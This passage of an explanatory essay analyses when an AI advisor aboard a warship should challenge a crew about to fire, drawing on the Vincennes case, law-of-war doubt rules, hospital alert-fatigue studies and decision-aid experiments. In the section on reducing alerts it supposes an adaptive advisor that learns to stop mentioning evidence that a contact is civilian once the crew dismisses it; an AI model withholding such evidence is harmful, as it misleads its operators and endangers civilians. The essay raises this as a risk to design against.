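However, selective advice also changed the kind of error people made. When Noti and Chen counted estimates above 30% as high risk, people with selective advice missed 51% of the defendants who went on to break the terms. People who always saw the advice missed 42%, and those who never saw it missed 36%. Selective advice also greatly reduced the share of harmless defendants whom people wrongly rated high risk, to 23%. Noti and Chen had trained the program to improve accuracy without giving either error extra weight. An air defense advisor trained the same way might spare more airliners but let more attackers through, even while its average score improved. The participants were also laypeople making predictions in an experiment instead of real decisions.

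An advisor trained to speak only when the operator will probably agree can stay silent when a challenge would help. The algorithm in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) gives advice only if the person is at least 50% likely to accept it. This avoids pointless disagreements, but it would have kept the advisor silent in the airliner example, where speaking is worth 91.6 even though the crew heeds fewer than half of the challenges.

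Designers of newer AI assistants face the same trade-off. *PASK* (2026) subtracts the disruption caused by interrupting from the value of help, and its system chooses between silence, a quick message that usually takes less than a second, and fuller assistance. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a retail assistant that forecasts what will happen if it intervenes and if it holds back. The paper also cites LlamaPIE, a 2025 system that separates deciding to speak from writing the message. An air defense advisor could use all three ideas. It needs to forecast whether the crew will fire if it says nothing, and it could prepare a message while waiting to see whether the crew needs one.

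Users' preferences are a weaker guide. The benchmark in *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) uses timing judgments from each conversation's participants and allows for their frequent disagreement. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who tried a game assistant disliked its unrequested advice, though they rarely objected to the content. Annoyance is a good reason for a game assistant to stay quiet, but a captain may be just as annoyed by a message that prevents a disaster. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites earlier research finding that interruptions do less damage at breaks between tasks. On a ship, that favors the start of a watch or a lull between contacts, but there may be no such break in the last minute before a shot.

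### Doubt in the law of war

The law also limits what a commander may attack. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds 174 states but not the United States, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". A similar presumption covers objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to reject any such presumption because it "would not account for the realities of war", as Nasu and Watts recall in *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023). Since 2023, the manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless available information indicates they are military objectives.

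A commander can still order an attack despite some doubt. Michael Schmitt, in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), argues that the commander must reasonably conclude that the target is military, and that how much doubt is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The manual's list of circumstances includes the time available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. These closely resemble c, F and M.

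But the legal test and the expected-value rule can still give different answers. In the crowded-ship example, an advisor following the rule stays silent at q = 0.2 and lets the crew fire at a contact that is probably a passenger plane. A commander would find it hard to argue that the information indicated a military objective when the odds were four to one against it. Schmitt's approach allows more doubt when the danger to one's own forces is great, but it is unclear whether it allows that much. Designers should therefore be wary of using the calculation to justify withholding strong evidence that a contact is civilian.

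Rules of engagement are a military's directives on when, where, how and against whom it may use force. They must comply with the law of war, as Human Rights Watch explains in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), but they can be more restrictive. The standing US rules, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, give unit commanders a right and an obligation to defend their units against "a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent". Unlike the civilian presumption, which concerns a contact's identity, this self-defense rule concerns what the contact is doing.

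The distinction affects which evidence an advisor should mention. The jet that hit the Stark was plainly military but belonged to a country the United States was not fighting, so its turn toward the ship was the important fact. In a declared war, a crew may often attack an enemy military aircraft whatever it is doing, so evidence that the aircraft is an airliner matters more. Cherry and Rizzotti argue in *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2021) that American troops often confuse these two grounds for using force and may hesitate to attack lawful targets as a result. An advisor that asked for proof of hostile intent when the rules did not require it would make that problem worse.

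The duty to check a target also matters. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. According to ULAG's *Analysis of the ECtHR Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the Court found that those planning the attack should have taken steps to verify whether the aircraft was military. The 2023 American manual similarly requires feasible precautions. Feasibility depends partly on the time left, so it is harder to argue that no check was possible when an advisor can suggest one that takes five seconds.

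*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the new American presumption could endanger both civilians and troops. Schmitt supports the change but accepts that it might make some troops too cautious. An advisor that repeated the presumption whenever it had any doubt would add to that risk.

### Delay, deception and unknown numbers

The rule already accounts for the danger that any delay can kill a crew, which officers might raise as an objection. When the ship is crowded, the rule usually has the advisor stay silent. But it depends on accurate estimates, and designers may underestimate b if they measure it in exercises where hesitation has no consequences. If a challenge would stop 90% of shots at real missiles instead of 30%, the break-even point in the crowded-ship example falls from 0.13 to 0.05. A designer who is unsure how a frightened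 crew will respond should assume a high b when a missile may be minutes or seconds away.

Deception is harder to deal with, because an enemy who knows what behavior makes the advisor doubt a threat can imitate it. The Vincennes's orders included a warning that a suicide attacker might do this. Suppose that 90% of airliners but only 1% of attackers fly along an air route with a civilian code. If the contact was equally likely to be either, seeing this behavior lowers the chance of an attack to about 1%. If half of all attackers copy the behavior, the chance falls only to 36%. The advisor should still speak at 36% when an airliner's 300 passengers are at stake. In the crowded-ship example, it should speak at 1% but stay silent at 36%.

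An advisor's designers should therefore assume that the enemy will study it, and should not rely on data from before it entered service. The advisor can put more weight on evidence that is hard to fake, such as a takeoff that a civilian controller confirms by telephone or a long track from a distant airport. An attacker imitating an airliner also has to stay high, slow and visible, which gives the crew more time. A patient enemy might still accept those disadvantages for one good shot at a warship. An enemy could also send many ambiguous contacts at once to keep both the advisor and the crew busy.

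In a new war, nobody will know q, a or b with any precision. Noti and Chen trained their program on 6,250 earlier predictions by people doing the same task, and a navy will have no comparable data on the first night of a war. The advisor can use Bayes' rule to update q as evidence arrives, but the starting figure may be badly wrong.

Uncertainty in these estimates matters less when the stakes are lopsided. In the airliner example at q = 0.2, speaking is worthwhile if the challenge would stop at least 2% of the shots at harmless contacts. In the crowded-ship example at q = 0.05, it would have to stop about 17%, which a designer could not safely assume. The advisor can repeat the calculation over the plausible range of each number. If the answer stays the same, the uncertainty does not affect the decision. If it changes, better estimates or an earlier message would help more than a more elaborate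 formula.

### When to speak and when to stay silent

An advisor should challenge a crew that is about to fire if it has specific evidence the crew has missed or misread, and if the crew still has time to check that evidence and stop. Speaking should also have a positive value across the plausible range of q, a and b, even allowing for the possibility that an enemy faked the evidence. This last condition is easy to meet when firing could kill an airliner's passengers, even if an attack is more likely than not, but very hard to meet when a missile may be seconds from a crowded ship.

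The advisor should wait if another reading could change its decision and will arrive while a challenge could still help. It should stay silent if its message would only repeat what the crew already knows, if the crew can no longer stop the shot and a second one is unlikely, or if its doubt is weak and a mistaken pause could lose the ship. Commanders and their lawyers should decide in advance what the advisor will do when it has strong evidence that a contact is civilian but the calculation favors silence.

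## Why frequent challenges stop being heeded

The rule for a single shot often favors speaking even when the challenge will probably be false. It treats the chance that a challenge stops a mistaken shot as fixed. But an advisor that applied a rule like this to every contact on every watch would make many false challenges. The crew would come to expect the next one to be false, so a challenge would be less likely to stop a mistaken shot.

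The rarer wrong readings are, the larger the share of an advisor's challenges that are false. Suppose an advisor catches 90% of wrong readings and wrongly challenges 5% of right ones. If 1 reading in 1,000 is wrong, under 2% of its challenges are justified (its positive predictive value). If the same advisor speaks only when a shot is imminent, and 2 in 11 of those readings are wrong, 80% of its challenges are justified.

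| | Challenges any reading | Speaks only before a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| Wrong readings | 100 | 200 |
| Justified challenges | 90 | 180 |
| False challenges | 4,995 | 45 |
| Share of challenges justified | 1.8% | 80% |
| Wrong readings among those not challenged | 1 in about 9,500 | 1 in 44 |

An advisor still free to challenge any reading would reach 80% only if it wrongly challenged no more than about 1 correct reading in 4,400, instead of 1 in 20. Choosing when the advisor should speak is probably much easier than making it that accurate.

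The figure of 2 in 11 comes from the Patriot engagements of 2003 and rests on only two mistakes. The eleven engagements all came from one weapon system in one short campaign, so they weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%, which would put the share of justified challenges between about 30% and 95%. The advisor might also be less accurate just before a shot, because the contacts that fool a crew are often hard to identify. If it caught only 60% of wrong readings and wrongly challenged 20% of right ones, 40% of its challenges would be justified, still more than twenty times the share for an advisor that challenges any reading.

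### Drug alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that warns doctors about their prescriptions, for instance when a drug interacts with another one or the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues still cited that range in 2017, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*.

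Override rates have hardly changed since. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reports rates of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one health system where pop-up alerts of all kinds appeared 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of staff time. That is just under five seconds per alert, about as long as an air defense crew might need to hear and check a short challenge.

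Many overrides are correct. A doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore warns against equating an override with fatigue or unsafe care. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

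The harm comes when people dismiss justified alerts along with the rest. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged about a third of them inappropriate. Some of these inappropriate overrides exposed patients to heart damage or sharp falls in blood pressure.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. People may be unable to pick out the useful alerts when there are too many useless ones, or any alert may lose its effect as it becomes familiar. The data covered 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York City over three and a half years. Each year, a typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders about recommended care and accepted about a fifth of them, and received about 1,000 drug alerts and accepted almost none.

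Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders, which was for flu shots, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then.

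These results suggest that useless alerts reduce clinicians' responses more than familiarity does. But six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed from the others in ways that the records didn't show. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite also found that doctors' response to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Van der Sijs and colleagues had found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

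Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. An advisor would probably gain little by repeating a challenge the crew has already rejected, unless it has new evidence.

People can keep heeding alerts for years if the alerts are relevant. The alert in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* warned doctors about prescribing certain painkillers to patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because the alert then seemed to contradict experience.

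### The cry-wolf effect in experiments

Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Hospital records seldom show which alerts were justified, but researchers can set the share of true alarms in an experiment. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so if they expected half to be true, they responded to about half.

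Responding to alarms only as often as they are true is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, responding to all of them is right 75% of the time, while responding to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time.

If a crew behaved like these students, it would heed fewer than two of the 90 justified challenges from the advisor that challenges any reading. Suppose the designers made this advisor stricter about when to challenge, so that it caught 60 of the 100 wrong readings but made only 100 false challenges. About 37.5% of its challenges would be justified, and the crew would heed 22 or 23 of the 60. The stricter advisor would detect a third fewer errors but prevent about fourteen times as many. Real crews won't follow the formula exactly, but an advisor that detects more errors can prevent fewer of them.

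People respond very differently when they can check an alarm. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which 256 students operated a simulated chemical plant. Between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true, depending on the group. In the first experiment, the students could not check the alarms. Of the 35 students for whom at most half the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them.

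In the next experiment, students could compare each alarm with the underlying data, which took about eight seconds. They ignored very few alarms and checked most of them even when only 10% were true. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. But when the researchers gave students another task at the same time, those whose alarms were true only 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them. When 30% of alarms were true, checking was still the most common response.

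A crew would therefore probably tolerate more false challenges if each one pointed to something the crew could check quickly. It can check "Contact is climbing" on a console in a second or two. But a crew in combat is at least as busy as the students with the extra task, and it may have only eight seconds. The students also lost the same number of points for either kind of error, so the results don't show how people behave when one kind could sink their ship.

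### When the advisor stays silent

An advisor can also fail by staying silent when the crew is wrong. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (taking no action when there is no alarm). False alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed problems mainly reduce reliance.

In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, the plant showed a green light when the system detected no problem. Students who could not check the light trusted it when it was right 86% to 98% of the time, however many false alarms they had received. When students could check it, they were much more sensitive to misses. They almost never checked when the green light was right 98% of the time, but checked about 40% of the time when it was right 93% of the time. At 93% accuracy, students with the extra task checked only about 9% of the time. The effects of false alarms and misses may not be completely separate,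 since other experiments the paper cites found that false alarms also reduced reliance.

A stricter advisor makes fewer false challenges but misses more errors. The advisor that speaks only before a shot would be silent in 875 of the 1,100 cases in the table, and the crew would be wrong in 20 of those. A crew that learned this might usefully check more for itself, but a busy crew would be more likely to treat the silence as approval. Designers should therefore tell crews how often the advisor misses an error, as well as how often its challenges are justified.

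### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated that, on average, people do worse with an automated aid than without it when the aid's reliability is below about 70%. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), they scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line relating these scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

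Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether software that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to show to more controllers. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured the size of each effect, not just its direction and significance. Their crossover point was 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two studies found that an aid did harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossover point. In the one study of combat identification, students did significantly better with an aid that was right 88% of the time. At 75% they also did better, but the difference was not significant.

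The estimate is also easy to misapply to an advisor, because it defines reliability as the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those in which it correctly stays silent. The advisor that challenges any reading scores 95% by this measure, even though 98% of its challenges are false. An advisor that never spoke would score 99.9%. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with the conflict software, which passed or failed their 65% test depending on how many correct silences they counted. They also looked for a minimum positive predictive value but found no reliable relationship between predictive value and performance.

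Designers therefore can't use 70% as a pass mark for an advisor, or assume that a crew will stop listening to a bad one. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people may keep relying on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it.

### Reducing and grading the challenges

Removing useless alerts helps, though sometimes only a little. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a larger change at a medical center where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut alerts by 75%, staff accepted more of them.

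Hospitals also sort alerts into tiers by severity. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. Much of the difference may reflect how much choice each tier left the doctor and how serious the problems were, so it doesn't show that tiers made doctors more attentive. But the lowest tier seems nearly useless, since 52,146 reminders stopped only 517 prescriptions, and a similar tier in an AI advisor would mostly add messages that operators ignore.

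*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* says that hospitals have shown three methods to be feasible only in single-site studies: tiered alerts, requiring doctors to justify overrides, and software that learns each doctor's responses and suppresses alerts accordingly. The last method would be risky for an air defense advisor, which could learn to stop mentioning evidence that a contact was civilian if the crew regularly dismissed it.

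A graded alarm shows how likely the problem is instead of only sounding or staying silent. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments in which such alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information to check. In the earlier figures, the advisor that challenges any reading makes 5,085 challenges, and the stricter version makes only the strongest 160. Of those 160, 37.5% are justified, compared with about 0.6% of the other 4,925. A crew that sees the same warning for both groups cannot tell them apart. A graded display would let the crew respond to the strong challenges and ignore the weak ones. If nobody should act on the weak ones, the advisor could instead record them for later review.

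Speaking only before an irreversible step, such as firing, has the largest effect in the arithmetic, but none of these studies measured it directly. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* offers some indirect support. Clinicians interviewed for the study said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

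If the advisor waits until the crew starts preparing to fire, the crew has less time to check, and the challenge is more likely to stop a justified shot. The advisor can avoid some of this by reporting facts about equipment and friendly aircraft earlier. On the Gettysburg, "IFF has failed five times" was true whatever the crew believed about any contact, and an advisor could have reported it once, in a quiet moment. Doubts about a particular contact are more often false, so the advisor could usually hold them until the crew prepares to fire.

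Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that after a single false alarm, people usually respond just as well to the next public warning if they understand why it happened, so explaining the error afterward may help. Trust is harder to restore after repeated false alarms. After a series of them in the American town of Carnation, one resident told Nautilus that if the siren sounded again she would wait and try to find out whether it was real, though she thought waiting was probably the wrong decision.

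Most of this research measures whether people accept alerts, which only roughly indicates whether the alerts prevent harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of drug-interaction software on patients as unproven.

### From hospitals to air defense crews

A clinician may see thousands of alerts a year, while many air defense crews will never have to decide whether to shoot down a possible airliner. If the advisor speaks only before a shot, a crew may hear its first real challenge while making that decision. The crew will not have grown tired of challenges, but it will have little experience in judging how far to trust one. It will have learned what it knows from exercises and from other crews. If an exercise contains far more mistaken shots than real operations do, the crew will learn to expect more justified challenges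 than it will get.

An advisor that challenges readings throughout a watch would create conditions much more like a hospital's. With 100 readings a day and the error rates in the table, the crew would hear about five false challenges a day and one justified challenge every eleven days. Over a six-month deployment, that adds up to about 900 false challenges and 16 justified ones.

Sailors and targeting staff have behaved much like hospital workers when warnings were too frequent. The sailor on the Stark switched off an alarm that sounded too easily, and staff preparing strikes on Iran reportedly ignored repeated warnings about outdated intelligence. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* similarly found that some nurses deliberately disabled or avoided patient alarms after too many false ones. The higher stakes might keep a crew more attentive than a doctor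 reading a routine reminder, and the hospital percentages probably don't carry over to a warship, but it would be unwise to assume that danger prevents alert fatigue.

A false challenge does more harm when the crew has more decisions still to come. In the earlier airliner example, speaking was worth 12.4 lives on average when there was an 80% chance that the contact was hostile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each false challenge lowers the chance that the crew heeds a later one by one percentage point. With 300 passengers at stake, each later justified challenge would then save three fewer lives on average. Since the present challenge has an 80% chance of being false, it leads to an average of 2.4 more deaths for each justified challenge still to come. The advisor should therefore speak unless the crew will need six or more justified challenges later. Crews also hear about each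 other's false alarms, so designers should count the decisions that the whole fleet will face.

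## How a challenge should be put and how much power it should have

The officer on the Vincennes who said "possible COMAIR" spoke in time and was right, but Captain Rogers only raised a hand in response. An advisor's challenge can fail in the same way, so designers must decide how to word it and how hard it should be to ignore. The options range from stating a fact that the crew may disregard to giving an instruction that the crew cannot override.

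| Strength | What the advisor does | Example from the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows the discrepancy | "Altitude rising, not falling." |
| 2 | Offers another explanation and a way to test it | "Could be Flight 655. Ask Sides." |
| 3 | Recommends an action | "Hold fire." |
| 4 | Requires a pause or an acknowledgement | "Read back the altitude before firing." |
| 5 | Takes priority over the crew | The firing key does not work. |

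A stronger challenge will usually stop more mistaken shots, but it will also stop more justified ones.

### Showing the discrepancy

In the mildest challenge, the advisor presents a measurement beside the belief it contradicts and lets the crew draw the conclusion. The main advantage is that the crew can check the measurement quickly. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarizes five studies with 731 participants on whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice from an AI. The explanations helped only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. A crew can check "altitude rising" with a glance at a console but might need minutes to check a paragraph about why the contact is probably civilian.

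The closest evidence comes from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program that the US Navy began after the Vincennes shootdown. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports on experienced officers in simulated battles, using displays then in service. Even with no lives at risk, they sometimes mixed up whether a contact was climbing or descending, confused track numbers, and kept their first view of a contact whatever they learned later. Investigators had considered all three mistakes in the Vincennes case.

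The TADMUS designers wanted a display that would leave the judgment to the officers. It used data the ship already had and showed each contact's past altitude and distance in a side view, so officers could see a climb without remembering earlier numbers. The paper also describes an arrow showing whether a contact's altitude was rising, steady or falling.

Eight teams of expert officers tried the display in a simulator. Each team centered on a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the fighting from the combat information center. The teams worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, and in two of them they had the new display in addition to their usual equipment. With the display, they identified significantly more of the contacts that five other experts considered critical, both early and midway through a scenario. Near the end there was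 no difference, perhaps because the dangerous contacts were obvious by then.

The teams also took significantly more of the required defensive actions against imminent threats in time, and spent less of their conversation passing sensor readings to one another. They did not issue more warnings or point targeting radars at more contacts, so the display seems to have made them more ready to defend the ship without making them more provocative.

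This is encouraging, but eight teams is a small sample and the researchers could not test the parts of the display separately. The teams used an earlier version of the display than the one the paper describes in detail, so they may not have had the altitude arrow. The reported measures also did not include mistaken shots, which matter most here.

A crew may not look at a displayed fact, or may accept it and still fire. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the new display only about two-thirds of the time, even though the officers had come to try it. Admiral Crowe argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could have attacked the Vincennes, so a crew convinced that it faced an F-14 could have heard "altitude rising" and concluded only that the F-14 was climbing.

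### Offering another explanation

A crew is more likely to give up a wrong reading if it has another one that fits the evidence. According to the analysis behind the TADMUS display, officers assessed the situation by matching it to patterns they knew in 87% of the exchanges of information involved. In another 12%, they built a new story to explain what they saw. An advisor can help the crew build such a story by naming an explanation it has not considered and suggesting how to test it.

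Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, describe a real officer who did this for himself. An aircraft was approaching an American cruiser from the direction of Iran, flying low and not answering IFF. Only its slow speed did not fit an attack. The air warfare officer tried to explain why an attacker would fly so slowly. If the pilot was searching for the ship by eye, he would not be flying in a straight line. If he already knew where the ship was, he should have been heading directly for it, and if he was searching by radar, the cruiser should have detected the signal. The officer considered one remaining explanation, that the pilot meant to fire blind, but thought it implausible. The officer held fire and pointed a targeting radar at the aircraft as a warning. The pilot immediately turned on his transponder, which gave a friendly reply.

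Cohen and his co-authors turned this way of thinking into a training course, also part of TADMUS. In an exercise called the crystal ball, the instructor tells officers that an infallible crystal ball shows their conclusion is wrong, although their observations are true. The officers have to explain how that could be. The instructor then rules out their explanation and asks for another. The aim is to reveal the assumptions behind the original conclusion, so that officers can test them or judge how plausible they are.

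The researchers tested the course twice. At the Surface Warfare Officers School in Rhode Island, 40 officers received 90 minutes of training and 20 others heard a lecture and held discussions on other subjects. At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, 35 officers received about four hours of training, and there was no control group. In both studies, officers watched simulated scenarios that stopped three times for questions about a contact's intent.

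| Measure | Rhode Island, trained officers compared with controls | California, after training compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence identified | 52% more | 58% more |
| Alternative explanations of intent | 9% more, not significant | 41% more |
| Agreement with the expert, in one of two scenarios | 77% against 43% | 81% against 60% |

The improvement in agreement with the expert is the most important result but the least secure. It appeared in only one of the two scenarios in each study, and in California it was significant at only one of the three stops. The expert was the retired officer who had written the scenarios. In the Rhode Island scenario where training helped, an approaching aircraft might have been on a rescue mission or using one as cover for an attack. The untrained officers were more inclined than the trained ones to call it hostile.

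The training did not make officers less sure of themselves. In both studies, the gap between their confidence in their favored explanation and in the next best one grew slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. In an Army test of similar training, reported in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues also found no loss of confidence. *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* reports two further experiments in which such instruction improved decisions, including those on problems the participants had not practiced. These results partly address the worry that considering alternatives will make a crew hesitate to act.

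But the people in these studies were trained and did not use an advisor. The officers also had a break to think, and they could not fire or maneuver during the scenarios. An advisor would supply the alternative instead of teaching the crew to look for one. This is faster, but the crew may then consider only the alternative it names.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI that was closer to an advisor. Twenty-five physicians thought aloud while treating simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI could recommend a treatment, point out unusual features of a case, or show what other doctors had done. These cues helped the physicians resolve contradictions and consider alternatives, but the physicians valued a cue only if it fitted the decision they were working on and told them something new. "Unidentified aircraft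 may be civilian" would probably meet neither condition, since every captain in the Gulf already knew it.

An explanation takes longer to absorb than a fact. The TADMUS display had a panel that listed the evidence for and against the computer's assessment of a contact, with the assumptions needed to accept it. Officers thought the panel would help them avoid shooting at friendly and neutral aircraft, but mainly when the evidence conflicted and they had time to read it. Someone determined to keep a belief can also explain away contrary evidence, as Lieutenant Tyler did when he decided that the aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor were bombers off course. The advisor should therefore include a way to test its challenge. For example, adding "Ask Sides" to "Could be Flight 655" could have given the crew new evidence within a minute, instead of only a claim to argue about.

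Cohen and his co-authors also object to expressing uncertainty as "70% chance hostile", because nobody can picture or plan for an average of an attacker and an airliner. An advisor may need such a number to decide whether to speak, but the crew will probably find a message easier to use if it names a specific alternative.

### Recommending that the crew hold fire

An advisor that makes a recommendation also draws the conclusion for the crew. This saves them time if they trust the recommendation, but they may reject it because it contradicts them, or accept it without checking. Two medical studies from 2026 suggest that experts do some of both.

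In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The researchers scored each answer by whether it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one genetic test requires.

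In the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts switched from their first answer to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and made a new one in 38. The researchers concluded that the experts were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them, whether or not it was right. The figures don't show how strong this reluctance was, because the 560 include images on which the AI and the expert agreed from the start. Some of the 67 switches may also have been ordinary inconsistency, since the experts made their two estimates weeks apart.

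The time limit made the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, average reliance rose from 0.48 without a limit to 0.54 with one. The experts made 19 of the harmful changes with the limit and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19 without it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On average, the AI still made the estimates more accurate.

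These findings are compatible because an expert can move an estimate halfway toward the AI's without crossing the threshold that would change the decision. A captain must either fire or hold fire, so reluctance to switch sides may matter more than how far advice moves estimates on average. But a captain who is already close to changing his mind may need little persuasion, and he is more likely to give way when rushed.

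Other research has found a different effect of haste. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people usually relied less on an AI when they had less time to revise an answer they had already given. Their situation is closer to that of a crew that has already identified an aircraft as an F-14 and hears a challenge in the last few seconds. A designer cannot assume either that a hurried crew will obey a recommendation or that it will ignore one.

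The second study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), concerned the form of the advice. In it, 228 American critical care physicians received up to six difficult written cases on which the AI often performed badly. Each physician decided one case unaided and saw one of three kinds of AI advice on the others. Five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments beforehand.

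| Advice shown | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No format differed significantly from having no advice, so the study does not show that any of them helped. Still, physicians did surprisingly well with the single recommendation, given how often it was poor. When it was poor, they tended to choose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these adjusted plans were often good. A few said the recommendation had made them think again, and one "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

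Telling physicians which options to avoid may have worked less well because it told them little about what to do, which 23 of them said they would rather have known. When the AI warned against a good treatment, they chose it in 4% of cases instead of 16%. "Hold fire" has a similar weakness, since it rules out one action without proposing another. "Query again and ask Sides" gives the crew something to do while it waits. The comparison is loose, because ruling out one of about fifteen treatments leaves many others, while ruling out a shot settles the main question of whether to fire. The physicians also took a median of 106 seconds per case, more than the Gettysburg's crew had between detecting the jets and firing.

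A captain could use a recommendation as the physicians did if he had options between firing and doing nothing, such as turning the ship, sending another warning or preparing a missile without launching it. Once he can only choose whether to fire, he has nothing to adjust, and if the recommendation is wrong, all he can do is reject it.

### Requiring a pause or an acknowledgement

An advisor can also make the crew do something before firing, such as wait three seconds, press a button or answer a question. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve the same purpose.

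*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, applied the idea to AI advice. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait for it or give their own answer first.

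When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people chose it 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing function. The forcing function also raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people working without any AI reached 49% on the same questions. It did not significantly change accuracy across all the questions, and people found the system more complex with it.

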